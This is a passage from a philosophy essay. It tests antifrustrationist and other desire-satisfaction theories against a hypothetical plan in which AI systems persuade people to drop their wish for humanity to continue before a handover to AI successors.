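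That is a good reply to the bomb, but not to the planners. Their handover kills nobody, so people still get their concerts and holidays. It frustrates only wishes about having children and about what happens after the present generation, which are far fewer than the wishes Chao relies on.

Chao accepts that adding up frustrations would rule out having children, since nobody can guarantee a child a life free of frustration, and proposes minimising the average per person instead. A new person is then acceptable if their expected frustration is below the average. Suppose the later generations in the example are 1,000 people with 5 points of frustration each, and the 100 living people each have 20 points unconnected with the handover. The average is about 6.4 if humanity continues, 30 if the planners override the wish, and 20 if they remove it first, so continuing gives by far the lowest average.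 But if the living people have only 2 points of other frustrations each, the averages are about 4.7, 12 and 2, and removing the wish gives the lowest.

So on this version, the ranking depends on whether later people will be less frustrated than we are. This is odd, because in the first case the later people improve the average without making any of the 100 less frustrated.

### Comparing the outcomes person by person

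Removing the wish matters much more under Fehige's own Pareto principle, where one option is better than another only if somebody has less frustration in it and nobody has more.

In the first case, the handover overrides the wish, and each of the 100 living people has 10 points more frustration than if humanity continues. The later people have less frustration under the handover, because they never exist and so score 0. Each option is worse for somebody, so neither beats the other.

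If the planners remove the wish first, the 100 living people have the same score whether or not the handover happens, and the later people still score better by not existing. Nobody has more frustration under the handover and some have less, so on this principle it is better than continuing. Removal contributed only a fifth of the improvement in the sum, but on this principle the two outcomes can't be compared without it.

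If even one of the 100 keeps the wish, this win is lost and the standoff returns. In the planners' world, persuading 99.9% of the 700 million would still leave 700,000 people who would be worse off under the handover. Someone adding up frustrations could treat theirs as negligible, but the Pareto principle doesn't allow that. So removing the wish is decisive only on the version of the theory that also requires removing it from everyone.

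The win also depends on the disputed claim that never existing can be better for someone. Without that claim, the comparison covers only the 100 living people. While they still wish humanity to continue, continuing is better for all of them than a handover that overrides their wish. Once the wish is removed, they do equally well either way. The planners then get the tie they first hoped for, however much frustration the human future contains, but only because later people aren't counted at all.

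The assumption about the AI successors matters here too. If even one of them had a frustrated preference, it would score better by never existing, and the standoff would return. In the sum, the handover would still beat continuing as long as the successors' frustrations came to less than 5,000. The safest successors for an antifrustrationist would be machines that wanted nothing. But advocates of a handover tend to hope for successors with rich inner lives, like Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor", and such minds would presumably want a great deal and not always get it.

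The argument supports a gentle extinction as strongly as a handover to AI, because an empty planet also scores 0. AI systems are needed only to persuade people and perhaps to look after the last of them.

### The other wishes that would have to go

A handover would very likely affect wishes other than the wish that humanity continue. For example, a forty-year-old teacher with two young children might want humanity to continue, but also want grandchildren. She wants her children to be safe, and to have families of their own if they would like to. She has written a textbook and hopes that pupils will use it long after she retires. If the planners remove only her wish that humanity continue, the handover still frustrates most of the others.

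This can reverse the result. Suppose that each of the 100 people in the example has other wishes that depend on later generations existing, with a combined strength of 60 per person. Removing only the wish that humanity continue and then handing over would score −6,000, worse than the −5,000 for continuing. A combined strength of 60 is plausible even though the wish about humanity has a strength of only 10, because many people want grandchildren much more than they want the species to survive. Under the Pareto principle, one person with one such wish would be enough to block the handover.

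For some people, the wish that humanity continue may be the wrong one to remove. Fehige and Wessels note that preference-based moral theories typically count only what people want for its own sake. Suppose a choir director wants there to be people in five hundred years only so that they can sing plainsong. If an AI system talked the director out of caring whether humanity continues, but left the love of people singing plainsong intact, the handover would be no better on these theories, because it would still frustrate the wish that counts.

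The planners might hope to satisfy some of these wishes rather than remove them. AI systems could go on reading the teacher's textbook, and that might be enough if she only wanted somebody to learn from it. Her wish for her children's safety is also compatible with the plan, provided everything goes as promised. But she may reasonably doubt the promise, because her children would grow old with nobody younger than themselves and would rely on machines for their care. If the machines stopped looking after them properly, the handover would frustrate one of her strongest wishes. Removing that wish in advance would mean making her stop caring what happens to her children.

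The wish for grandchildren is different, because no amount of care can reconcile it with a plan under which nobody has more children. The planners would have to remove it from everyone who has it, including many people who never wished for humanity to continue. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about a third of people didn't call human extinction bad, but nothing suggests that they don't want families. One round of conversations wouldn't be enough either, because children who are six when the programme starts will grow up among books, songs and relatives that make having a family seem desirable, and some of them will want one.

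None of this refutes an antifrustrationist who is willing to remove enough wishes. If the planners could cleanly remove every wish that depends on later generations, from everybody, the score would go back to 0. The teacher would no longer want grandchildren, care whether anyone uses her textbook or hope that her children will have families. In Fehige's terms, she would be no worse off than if she had got everything she hoped for.

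The planners could avoid such drastic changes by letting everyone who wants grandchildren have them, and starting the conversations with the next generation instead. But those grandchildren would probably want grandchildren too.

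## Whether removal leaves frustrations behind

An example with one person and specific dates makes it easiest to judge whether a wish still counts after someone has lost it. Suppose a nurse starts wanting humanity to continue in 2030, when her first child is born. In 2040 an AI system talks her out of it. The handover comes in 2050, and she lives contentedly until 2080. She held the wish for ten years and it was never fulfilled, but she had lost it long before humanity failed to continue.

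Desire theorists disagree about whether such a person has lost anything. Some hold that a desire counts only if the person still has it when the thing desired happens or fails to happen. On this concurrent view, the nurse's wish leaves no frustration behind. Others hold that a desire counts no matter when the person had it. On this whole-life view, the handover frustrates what the nurse wanted in the 2030s, and removing the wish can at most stop more frustration from building up after 2040.

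### Counting only the wishes people still have

The case for the concurrent view comes largely from wishes that people outgrow. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, imagines wanting all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, then coming to want easy listening a week beforehand. If all his desires count, his friends might do best to play music he no longer wants to hear. Counting only present desires doesn't work either. Someone who wants pushpin (a trivial game) today, but will want poetry for the rest of their life, would be better off with permanent poetry than permanent pushpin. The philosopher Richard Brandt once defended the desire theory, but gave it up because he came to think it had no satisfactory way of handling unstable desires.

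Heathwood's solution is to count a desire as satisfied only while the person both wants the thing and has it. He had already defended this requirement in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005). If someone wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when they no longer want it, their desire for fame was not satisfied, however long they had wanted it. The requirement also explains why we gain nothing from things we stop wanting once we have them, which Henry Sidgwick called Dead Sea apples, "mere dust and ashes in the eating."

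These examples are about getting what one wants, but the planners need a claim about not getting it. If a desire lapses before its object fails to happen, an antifrustrationist has to decide whether the desire was frustrated, which scores −10, or merely unsatisfied, which scores 0. The natural extension of Heathwood's requirement is that a failure counts only if someone wants the thing while it is failing to happen. From 2030 to 2040 the nurse wants there to be people, and there are. When births stop in 2050 she no longer has that wish, so she scores 0.

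*The Desire Machine*, a paper about a device that makes people want whatever actually happens, notes that the concurrent view can give someone a reason not to lose a desire, because they don't benefit if the thing they wanted comes about after they have stopped wanting it. An antifrustrationist who accepts the concurrent view doesn't have this reason to keep any wish, because antifrustrationism holds that having a satisfied desire is no better than not having the desire.

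The concurrent view makes some serious wrongs very easy to erase. Suppose a developer wants to demolish a chapel that a village has loved for centuries. If he bulldozes it, he frustrates the villagers' wish to keep it. If he first drugs their water to make them indifferent to the chapel, and bulldozes it a week later, he frustrates no wish about the chapel. The view treats the villagers' loss of interest the same way it treats people outgrowing their tastes in music, which was the case that made it attractive.

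It also has an odd consequence for the wish that humanity continue, because most of what this wish is about lies beyond the lifetime of the person who has it. The nurse wanted there to be people in 2060, and also in 2500. If she had kept her wish, the end of births in 2050 would have frustrated part of it while she was still alive. But by 2500 she would have been dead for 420 years, so the absence of people then could never coincide with her wanting them. On a strict concurrent view, that part of her wish never counts, whether the planners remove it or override it, and they would not need to talk someone out of a wish that was only about the distant future.

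Heathwood admits leaving it unclear whether desires about the future can ever be concurrently satisfied. He sets the problem aside because he prefers the theory that people do well to the extent that they believe they are getting what they want. That theory would make the planners' task even easier, because they could leave the wish in place and tell everyone that humanity was thriving in a distant colony.

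### Counting wishes whenever people had them

The best-known case for taking past desires seriously comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines spending fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund for its preservation. Throughout that time, his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then he becomes captivated by something else and stops caring about the city. Parfit asks whether he still has a reason to pay. If it makes no difference when a person has a desire, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, the answer may have to be yes. He has only a few years left, and his desires in that time may count for less than the ones he held for fifty years.

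Some desires don't raise this problem because they are, in Parfit's phrase, "conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like it by then. One can find out whether a desire is conditional in this way by asking the person who has it. If someone had asked Parfit during the fifty years whether he wanted Venice saved even if he later stopped caring, he would have said yes. In 2035, the nurse would probably have said much the same about humanity. She wanted there to be people long after her death, so her wish can't have depended on her still having it then.

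In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner argues that satisfying desires people no longer have affects their well-being. If the same is true of frustrating them, the nurse has a negative score. How negative it is depends on whether it matters how long she had the wish. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* raises this question for anyone trying to measure a person's total desire satisfaction. Parfit finds it plausible that a person's strongest desire counts for more if held for fifty years than for five minutes, but thinks the answer is unclear for weak desires.

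If duration doesn't matter, the nurse's wish scores −10 whether she gives it up in 2040 or keeps it until she dies, so removing it achieves nothing. Suppose instead that frustration grows in proportion to how long she has the wish, and that having it from 2030 to 2080 would score −10. If it is removed in 2040, the ten years she had it score −2, so removal prevents most of the frustration but not all of it.

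On this version, removal prevents less frustration for older people. Suppose that people acquire the wish at twenty and live to eighty-five. A woman of seventy has already had it for 50 of the 65 years, so removing it prevents less than a quarter of the frustration. For a man of twenty-five, it would prevent more than nine tenths. The planners would do better to start with the young, and best to keep children from acquiring the wish.

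The correction doesn't change the ranking if we only add up frustrations. In the example with 100 people, removal followed by the handover would score −200 or −1,000 instead of 0, still far above the −5,000 for letting humanity continue. But the correction does change the result under Fehige's Pareto principle. On the whole-life view, each of the 100 has 2 or 10 points more frustration under the handover than if humanity continues, so neither outcome is better than the other, even if the planners persuade everyone.

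The whole-life view also has problems. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a man called Tom who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly opposed to selling but now has some interest in it. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom ought to keep the house, frustrating what his sister wants today for the sake of what she used to want. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this hard to accept, but also sees a problem with ignoring past preferences because satisfying them gives nobody any new experience. By that reasoning, if someone wanted the rhino to survive, the death of the last rhinos wouldn't matter to them as long as they never found out.

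If outgrown wishes still count as frustrated, antifrustrationists have a bigger problem than other desire theorists. Most adults once had wishes they outgrew without fulfilling, such as becoming an astronaut or marrying a childhood crush. A theorist who counts fulfilled wishes as good can weigh them against these frustrations. On Fehige's view nothing can make up for a frustrated wish, so growing up would leave almost everyone with many permanent frustrations.

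One way to shorten the list is to ignore wishes that people gave up because they changed their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can rationally ignore such a wish, since it depended on a judgement they now reject, unless they regard the change as a corruption. On this view, the planners' methods would matter. If the AI system convinced the nurse that the end of humanity would be no great loss, she could dismiss her old wish as a mistake. But if a drug had made the wish fade, the wish would still count, because she would not have rejected the judgement behind it.

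But Parfit points out that the same reasoning applies to future desires. Someone who now values risk and spontaneity may expect to value security and status in twenty years, and may refuse to give those later values any weight. In 2035 the nurse could likewise have said that her future indifference would rest on a judgement she rejected. Her change of mind doesn't by itself show which of the two judgements should count.

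Rønnow-Rasmussen considers and rejects another compromise, which is to count a past preference only where it doesn't conflict with a present one. This would give the right answer about Tom's sister and the birthday party. But it would count the nurse's old wish in full, because she has stopped caring and has no present wish that conflicts with it. To cancel the old wish, the planners would have to give her a new wish for the handover, which antifrustrationism otherwise gives them no reason to do. Rønnow-Rasmussen's objection to the compromise is that the intrinsic value of satisfying a preference shouldn't depend on what other preferences exist.

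Rønnow-Rasmussen also suggests that people who seem to have lost a desire may still have it and have only acquired a stronger one. If that happened to the nurse in 2040, she still had her wish in 2050, and the handover frustrated it even on the concurrent view. The planners would need to be sure that they had removed the wish and not just given her a stronger one.

### When the nurse would have been worse off

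Critics of the whole-life view can ask when the handover was bad for the nurse. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo, 2025) compares the main answers desire theorists have given to the parallel question about benefits. Applied to frustration, these answers give the following results.

| View | When the handover is bad for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Time of desire | In the 2030s, while she has the wish |
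| Time of object | From 2050, when births stop |
| Later time | From 2050, because that comes after the wish |
| Fusion | In both periods taken together, but in neither alone |
| Concurrentism | Never |
| No-future time of desire | Never |

Choo defends the view in the last row. On this view, people can benefit from desires about the past, such as a fifty-year-old's wish that she sang well as a student, but not from a desire about the future that they have lost by the time it comes true. In Choo's example, Gary longs at twenty-one to live in Japan, has lost all interest by his late twenties, and at thirty has to go there for work. He doesn't mind going, but living there doesn't seem to make his life better. Choo lists Bykvist (2003), in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences*, among the philosophers who share this reaction, but admits that not everyone does. Choo also accepts that posthumous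 events can't benefit people, so any reason to respect the wishes of the dead must be something other than benefit to them.

The argument behind the example uses two principles. The first is that something can't benefit you at a time when you don't want it, because what is good for you must engage you in some way. The second is that something can't benefit you before all the conditions for the benefit are in place. If both principles also hold for harms, there is no time at which the handover could be bad for the nurse. The first rules out 2050, when she no longer has the wish, and the second rules out the 2030s, when nothing has yet gone wrong.

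According to Choo, Bruckner answers that later events can determine what was true earlier. A shooting counts as a killing only if the victim dies, perhaps weeks later. Similarly, the handover in 2050 could make it true that the nurse's wish was already frustrated in 2035. Choo replies that by this reasoning a desire could be satisfied decades before anyone has it, provided it was always true that someone would have it and that what they desired would happen.

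An antifrustrationist may not need to say when a benefit or harm occurs. Fehige's thesis ranks whole worlds, which requires knowing only whether a preference was frustrated. Choo thinks it odd for a benefit to have no date when the desire and its object both have one. It is odd, but this is a bigger problem for a theory of how well someone's week went than for one that compares entire histories.

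Gary's case may also seem easy because so little depends on where he lives. Choo also describes a man who wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he still wants to by then. If he became indifferent and abandoned her, it would be natural to say that a deep desire of his had been frustrated, quite apart from the harm to her. The nurse's wish for humanity to continue is more like this man's desire than Gary's youthful enthusiasm for Japan.

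### Preferences about one's own preferences

Even on the concurrent view, removing a wish can frustrate a second-order preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. Zinke, for example, very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. Similarly, if the nurse wants nobody to tamper with her wish that humanity continue, removing that wish frustrates a preference she still has.

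Suppose that each of the 100 people in the example has a second-order preference of strength 4 against having the wish altered. The wish itself has a strength of 10, so overriding it scores −1,000 and removing it scores −400, which makes removal better. If the second-order preferences had a strength of 15, removal would score −1,500 and overriding the wish would be better. The two policies score the same when each person's second-order preference is as strong as the wish. They can also score the same when only some people object, since 40 people with second-order preferences of strength 25 would give removal a score of −1,000.

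Someone who only weakly wishes for humanity to continue, and who rarely thinks about the year 2500, could plausibly still be horrified by the idea of an AI system adjusting what they want.

Strong second-order preferences do little to save humanity, however. For someone adding up frustrations, even a score of −1,500 is much better than the −5,000 for continuing. Removal followed by the handover would be worse than continuing only if the second-order preferences had an average strength of more than 50. Even then, the planners could override the wish without altering anyone's mind, which would score −1,000 because it wouldn't frustrate the second-order preferences.

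Frustration at the removal itself matters more under the Pareto principle, because one person who minds having their wish removed, however slightly, is enough to prevent the handover from counting as better. That person has more frustration after a removal and handover than if humanity had continued undisturbed.

### Changing the higher preference first

Zinke responds to the objection by arguing that if someone has a second-order preference against losing a wish, the right procedure is to change that preference first. The AI system could spend 2038 and 2039 making the nurse relaxed about having her mind changed, and only then start changing her wish about humanity. If she also had a third-order preference for keeping the second-order one, it would have to start with that one. If there were no highest-order preference, it would have to change all the relevant preferences at once. Zinke concedes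 that this would be very demanding in practice, but thinks the difficulty is irrelevant to which outcome would be best.

If the planners work in this order, they remove each preference before anyone acts against it. That is enough on the concurrent view, but not on the whole-life view. In 2035 the nurse wanted nobody ever to alter her wish, and in 2040 somebody altered it. Making her indifferent to the alteration beforehand doesn't cancel that frustration, just as making her indifferent to whether humanity continues doesn't cancel the frustration of her original wish. Zinke's reply therefore works only if past preferences don't count.

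Zinke allows one possible exception. Someone might prefer that nobody interfere with this very preference, or with any of their preferences, including this one. Such a preference applies to itself, so there is no higher preference for the planners to change first. Zinke isn't sure the idea makes sense, but thinks that if it does, nobody can change such a preference without violating it. The general version seems ordinary, since someone who doesn't want a machine to rewire his mind presumably also doesn't want one to remove that preference.

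Removing a self-protecting preference frustrates it only if past preferences count. Suppose someone wants never to lose this very preference, and a device deletes it in an instant. He stops minding the loss at the moment it happens, so he never wants the preference and lacks it at the same time. On the concurrent view, it is therefore never frustrated. On the whole-life view, it is frustrated as soon as he loses it, because he wanted to keep it and didn't.

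If he objects to the interference itself rather than to the loss, a slow method would frustrate him even on the concurrent view, because it would interfere while he still objected. The planners' patient conversations could frustrate him for years, whereas an overnight drug might hardly frustrate him at all. An antifrustrationist who accepts the concurrent view would then have a reason to prefer the drug, although most people would think the conversations far more respectful.

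Zinke adds that satisfying all of a person's other preferences might outweigh violating a self-protecting one. Antifrustrationists can't use this reply, because the only benefit they can count is the frustrations that removal prevents. For the wish that humanity continue, those come to 10 per person.

### Hidden desires to stay the same

Few people have considered whether they want to keep wanting humanity to continue. But Yu argues in *Hidden Desires* that people have many desires about their own psychology that are easy to overlook. On Yu's account, a desire can be just a disposition, such as a tendency to feel repelled by the thought of something, so people can have one without having put it into words.

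Yu's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, is an Air Force pilot called Faith who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests and become one, or take a pill that replaces this desire with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. If both desires have strength 5, the two options score equally on a symmetric desire theory, yet taking the tests seems clearly better for her. Yu explains the difference by supposing that Faith also has a hidden desire, of strength 3, to keep wanting to be an astronaut. Becoming an astronaut then scores 5 + 3 = 8, and taking the pill scores 5 − 3 = 2.

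An objector could imagine a pill that also creates a desire of strength 3 to lose the old ambition. This raises the pill's score to 5, which is still below 8. If the new desire had strength 6, the scores would be equal, and Yu accepts that Faith's self-interest would then favour neither option. Faith is better protected under antifrustrationism, where becoming an astronaut scores 0 and all three pills score −3. On this view, no newly created desire can compensate for the frustrated one.

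However, these sums hold only if the hidden desire still counts after Faith has taken the pill. It makes sense to count it if the pill removes only her ambition and leaves her wanting it back. A more thorough pill would remove the hidden desire too, and its score would then depend on whether past desires count. On the concurrent view, an antifrustrationist would have to score that pill at 0, the same as becoming an astronaut. On the whole-life view, the hidden desire and the lost ambition would both count, and the pill would score −8.

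Yu discusses three kinds of hidden desire, which don't protect the wish that humanity continue equally well. The first is a desire to keep the desires that are central to one's identity. A lifelong Boston Red Sox fan wants to go on wanting the team to win, whereas someone who wants potato chips may not care whether that desire lasts. For a choir director who has given her life to passing on a tradition, the wish that humanity continue may well be central. For many others, it is probably more like the desire for potato chips.

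The second is a desire not to have one's psychology changed by artificial means. Yu observes that we don't mind coming to like classical music because our friends play it, but would be uneasy if a drug had caused the change. Far more people have this desire, since it doesn't require caring much about humanity. It would count against using a drug, but less clearly against a conversation with an AI system, and Yu leaves open what makes a method artificial.

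The third is a desire for a meaningful life, which on the account Yu adopts involves setting, pursuing and achieving goals. Someone who spent thirty years trying to prevent human extinction, then lost interest just before the handover, would have a strong claim to this kind of protection.

*The Desire Machine* finds that judging every change of desire by the desires a person had beforehand would condemn almost all such changes, including those that come with growing up. Yu's hidden desires avoid this result because they concern only some desires and some ways of changing them, so none of them amounts to a general wish never to change.

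The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* objects that hidden desires don't fully explain what is wrong with such pills. It imagines a happily married philosopher whose pill would make him abandon his family and his work for the pleasure of reading about science. Even if his new satisfactions outweigh everything the pill frustrates, including hidden desires, taking it against his wishes still seems worse for him. The essay concludes that a good theory must count his original attitudes as less satisfied or more frustrated if he takes the pill, and must not let his new ones fully compensate for that. Antifrustrationism automatically meets the second requirement, but after a thorough removal it can meet the first only by counting desires he no longer has.

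### Which versions can treat removal as free

Suppose that since 2030 each of the 100 people has had the wish, with a strength of 10, and an ordinary second-order preference for keeping it, with a strength of 4. Both would last until 2080 without interference. If we count the wish as failing in 2050, when births stop, the policies score as follows for these people.

| Policy before the handover | Concurrent view | Whole-life view, duration ignored | Whole-life view, weighted by years held |
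|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wish intact | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Remove only the wish | −400 | −1,400 | −600 |
| Remove the second-order preference, then the wish | 0 | −1,400 | −280 |

Removal avoids frustration entirely only on the concurrent view, and only if the planners first remove every preference against removal. If past preferences count regardless of how long people held them, removal is worse than overriding the wish, because it leaves the original frustration in place and adds another. Planners who accepted that version would have a reason to leave people's minds alone. If frustration instead grows with the time people held the wish, removal is worth doing but still leaves some frustration, which is enough to block the handover under the Pareto principle.

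The whole-life view would also give a score of 0 if both preferences were conditional on their own persistence. It is hard to believe that the wish about humanity is conditional in this way, and harder still to believe it of the preference for keeping that wish. A preference against having one's mind changed would be almost useless if it stopped applying as soon as the change was made.

Fehige's claim that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as none doesn't settle whether removing a wish leaves a frustration behind. An antifrustrationist who wants to say it doesn't has to add that a frustrated wish matters only while somebody has it. Taken strictly, that addition also gives no weight to anyone's wish for people to exist after their own death, since they will no longer have the wish when it is frustrated. Much of what people want when they want humanity to continue is of this kind, and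 the planners would have had no frustration to remove there.

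## Preference theories that favour fulfilling the wish over removing it

An antifrustrationist who wants to protect the wish that humanity continue has to argue that a wish still counts after it is lost. Other desire theorists don't need that argument, because they think the aim should be to give people what they want, rather than to ensure that they have satisfied preferences or no frustrated ones. The nurse wanted there to be people after her death, and removing that wish does nothing to bring this about.

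### Bare persons and Arneson's pill

John Rawls similarly objected in 1982 that if overall satisfaction is all that matters, people become "bare persons", who would take up any new aim and be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever this promised them more satisfaction.

Richard Arneson's example of a pill illustrates the complaint. St. Jules modelled the case of the happily married philosopher on it. The pill would instantly erase Arneson's love for his spouse Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He would then want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would be more satisfied over his lifetime. Suppose his present attachments have a combined strength of 100, the new tastes would have a strength of 120, and either set would be fully satisfied. If lost desires don't count, the pill is better for him by 20 points on the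 symmetric view, and a friend who secretly put it in his coffee would be benefiting him.

Arneson's verdict was milder. He wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* that we would then seem to have no reason to prevent the accident.

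An antifrustrationist who ignores lost desires also has to rate taking the pill and refusing it equally, since a man who has everything he wants scores 0 either way. But if the marriage is imperfect, say because Sam refuses to move to the mountains and Arneson minds, the pill comes out ahead. Such an antifrustrationist is a bare person in another way, because although new satisfactions wouldn't tempt him, he would give up any attachment to escape the disappointments that come with it.

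### Barry's answer and the reactive view

The political philosopher Brian Barry answered Rawls in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989). He accepted that the charge succeeds if the goal is for people to have as many satisfied desires as possible, but thought it more plausible that the good is satisfying "the wants that I actually have". Barry adapted a slogan from some philosophers in population ethics, who favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In his version, one is "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

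*Inducing Desire Satisfactions* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, traces the opposing view to an ambiguity. "I want my desires to be satisfied" can mean that I want the particular things I now want, or that I want to have satisfied desires, whatever they are for. Someone could benefit me by making me long to count blades of grass and then giving me a lawn only on the second reading.

A commenter objected that we do sometimes want people to get whatever they turn out to want, as parents do for their children and people saving for retirement do for themselves. The blogger replied that few parents would let a mad scientist turn their child into a very satisfied grass counter. We are relaxed about future desires because we expect them to grow sensibly out of present ones. This reply works against pills, but less clearly against the planners' conversations, which might lead the nurse to indifference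 by small steps that each make sense to her.

Alexander Dietz (2023) calls Barry's position the reactive view, which holds that we benefit people by satisfying desires they already have, not by giving them new desires that are satisfied. He calls the opposing position proactive. One of his arguments for the reactive view compares desires with beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires. Changing the world to make one's false beliefs true would reverse this, and making people want what they will get anyway can seem a similar kind of cheating. Removing a wish without replacing it is more like avoiding false beliefs by having no beliefs.

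Another argument draws on the philosopher Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for a person has to suit that person. If hypnosis or indoctrination gives a woman new concerns, she may get everything she then cares about, but Rosati would say that "she has been made to fit them".

The reactive view also has trouble explaining how much some people lose by dying, while the proactive view accounts for this easily. A carefree teenager may want nothing in particular from the distant future, and a heartbroken lover may want nothing from it at all. Their deaths would still deprive them of a great deal, including the satisfaction of many desires they don't have yet.

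### Whether antifrustrationism is a reactive view

Antifrustrationism leads to the reactive answer about creating desires, because a new satisfied desire adds nothing, but Dietz denies that it is a reactive view. Hedonists think pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it. Similarly, antifrustrationists think frustration is bad for people whether or not they want to avoid frustration as such. Dietz compares this to a theory on which delusion is bad for people but knowledge isn't good for them. Both theories treat a state as something to avoid, rather than starting from what the person cares about.

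Dietz's argument is about how to classify the theory, but it helps explain why the planners find antifrustrationism convenient. If the aim is to have no frustrated wishes, they can achieve it either by giving the nurse what she wants or by making her stop wanting it. But the nurse wanted there to be people, rather than to be free of frustrated wishes.

An antifrustrationist could reply that frustration is bad only because people care about what they are missing, so nothing is bad once they stop caring. This reply depends on judging the plan by the attitudes it will produce. When the planners decide, the nurse still cares, and from her point of view, losing the wish is a step towards losing what she wants.

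St. Jules views antifrustrationism more favourably, because he thinks it overrides people less than the symmetric view does. Under antifrustrationism, as in his example of the woman in the village, new satisfied preferences can never make up for frustrating an old one, including a preference not to have one's mind changed.

This is an advantage when somebody proposes to replace a wish. But planners who merely remove the old wish don't claim that any new satisfaction compensates for it. Their gain comes entirely from there being one less wish to frustrate, which St. Jules's argument doesn't address. Dietz and St. Jules can both be right, because antifrustrationism can rule out replacing a wish for the sake of new satisfaction without ruling out removing it.

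### Leaving out desires that depend on the choice

The reactive view is surprisingly hard to turn into a full theory. Dietz tests candidate theories on the case of a woman hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis does her no good, but once she wants the book, getting it benefits her. A bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming and can't stop it can also benefit her by ordering the book in advance.

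A theorist might ignore desires that have the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or an infomercial. Dietz objects that the woman would then gain nothing from a book she now really wants. In the planners' case, this rule would cancel the value of an implanted wish for the handover, but it wouldn't restore a wish they had already removed.

Counting only the desires people have now doesn't work either. That rule implies that the plan is bad for the nurse in 2039, when she has the wish, but not in 2050, when she no longer has it. Dietz finds it implausible that how well a whole life goes should depend on when someone asks. The rule also gives people no reason to save money they will want only later.

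Under Dietz's most promising candidate, each person should ignore any desire whose existence depends on what they are about to do. The hypnotist therefore ignores the desire he is about to create, but has to count it once he has created it. The bystander has to count it because she can't affect whether it arises. This gives the right answer in all three cases.

The rule can backfire when applied to the wish that humanity continue. In 2040 the planners control whether the nurse will still want humanity to continue in 2050. If her desire in 2050 is separate from her desire in 2035, it depends on their choice, and the rule lets them disregard it. A rule meant to stop people from gaining by desires they create would then let the planners ignore a wish because they can destroy it, and the more persuasive their AI system, the fewer wishes they would have to consider.

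The nurse is better protected if her wish is a single desire that began in 2030. Nothing the planners do in 2040 can change the fact that it existed, so they have to count it. But to protect her after she has lost the wish, they also have to accept that past desires matter.

Dietz himself objects that the rule makes a person's welfare depend on who is assessing it and on what that assessor can influence. A man might count as doing well when his neighbour assesses him but badly when his wife does, simply because she has more influence over what he wants. The rule also excludes a created desire only for the person who creates it. If the planners gave the nurse a wish for the handover, a neighbour with no influence over that wish would have to regard the new, satisfied wish as a benefit to her, and so would the nurse herself if she had no control over it.

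### Valuing the thing desired

Another approach places value in what a preference is for rather than in its satisfaction. Wlodek Rabinowicz takes this view in *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996), a debate over two readings of preference utilitarianism, while Jan Österberg places value in the satisfaction itself. In a shorter Swedish paper, Rabinowicz (1996) explains that they were trying to clarify their disagreement, not resolve it.

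They link the readings to two ways of being impartial. A benevolent spectator wishes everyone well without necessarily wanting what they want. A participant imagines being each person in turn and adopts their preferences. Someone who adopted the nurse's wish would find the existence of people in 2500 attractive, but not her ceasing to care about it. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find the participant's route to Rabinowicz's reading plausible, but not the spectator's route to Österberg's. They ask why such a detached spectator should care whether humans get what they want if he doesn't care about the things they want.

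Rabinowicz gives an example very close to the wish that humanity continue. If we want the rain forests to survive even in a situation where nobody would care about them, then on his view their survival would be valuable in that situation, although it would satisfy no one. The same goes for human beings. In 2035 the nurse wanted there to be people after her death whether or not she still cared by then, so making her indifferent would not reduce the value of there being people.

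On Rabinowicz's view, people's actual preferences determine what is valuable, even in imagined situations where they have different ones. But the planners would change people's actual preferences. By 2050 everybody might be indifferent to whether humanity continues, and a rule about imagined situations doesn't settle whether the preferences of 2035 or those of 2050 determine what is valuable. The view protects the wish from removal only if the earlier preferences still count after people have lost them.

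Critics also doubt that this is a form of utilitarianism. McNaughton and Garrard point out that, on Rabinowicz's view, a world containing no preferences could be valuable, even though nobody in it would fare well or badly. The extreme case would be people who want a world without sentient beings. This case is somewhat realistic, since a small minority in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues called human extinction good.

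van Roojen (1996) suggests that Rabinowicz's view makes more sense if people's preferences are evidence of what is valuable. In that case we should rely on informed and careful preferences rather than whatever people happen to want. It would also make the planners' conversations look like tampering with the evidence. Talking everyone out of the belief that humanity is worth continuing wouldn't make it worthless, any more than making everyone forget a proof would make the theorem false. But the case for continuing would then rest on humanity's value, and preferences would only help us to find out about it.

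*On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) defends a similar view about what is good for an individual. If Ronnie wants to dance, dancing is what is good for him. His desire explains why it is good, but isn't part of what is good. On the rival view, the good thing is the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. Van Weelden thinks the rival view fits Ronnie's outlook less well, but grants that both may give the same answer about how well off he is. If they do, choosing one over the other can't by itself make removing a wish worse than fulfilling it.

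Dale Dorsey (2019) goes further by separating what people have reason to do from how well off they will be. On his account, you have a self-interested reason to do something only if it would promote something you would want whether or not you did it. He adapts Arneson's pill to an athlete who dreams of Olympic-quality achievements and can expect mixed success. The pill would make the athlete want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which is easy. Dorsey thinks it would be "a terrible tragedy" to settle for that, even if the pill gave the athlete a higher welfare score.

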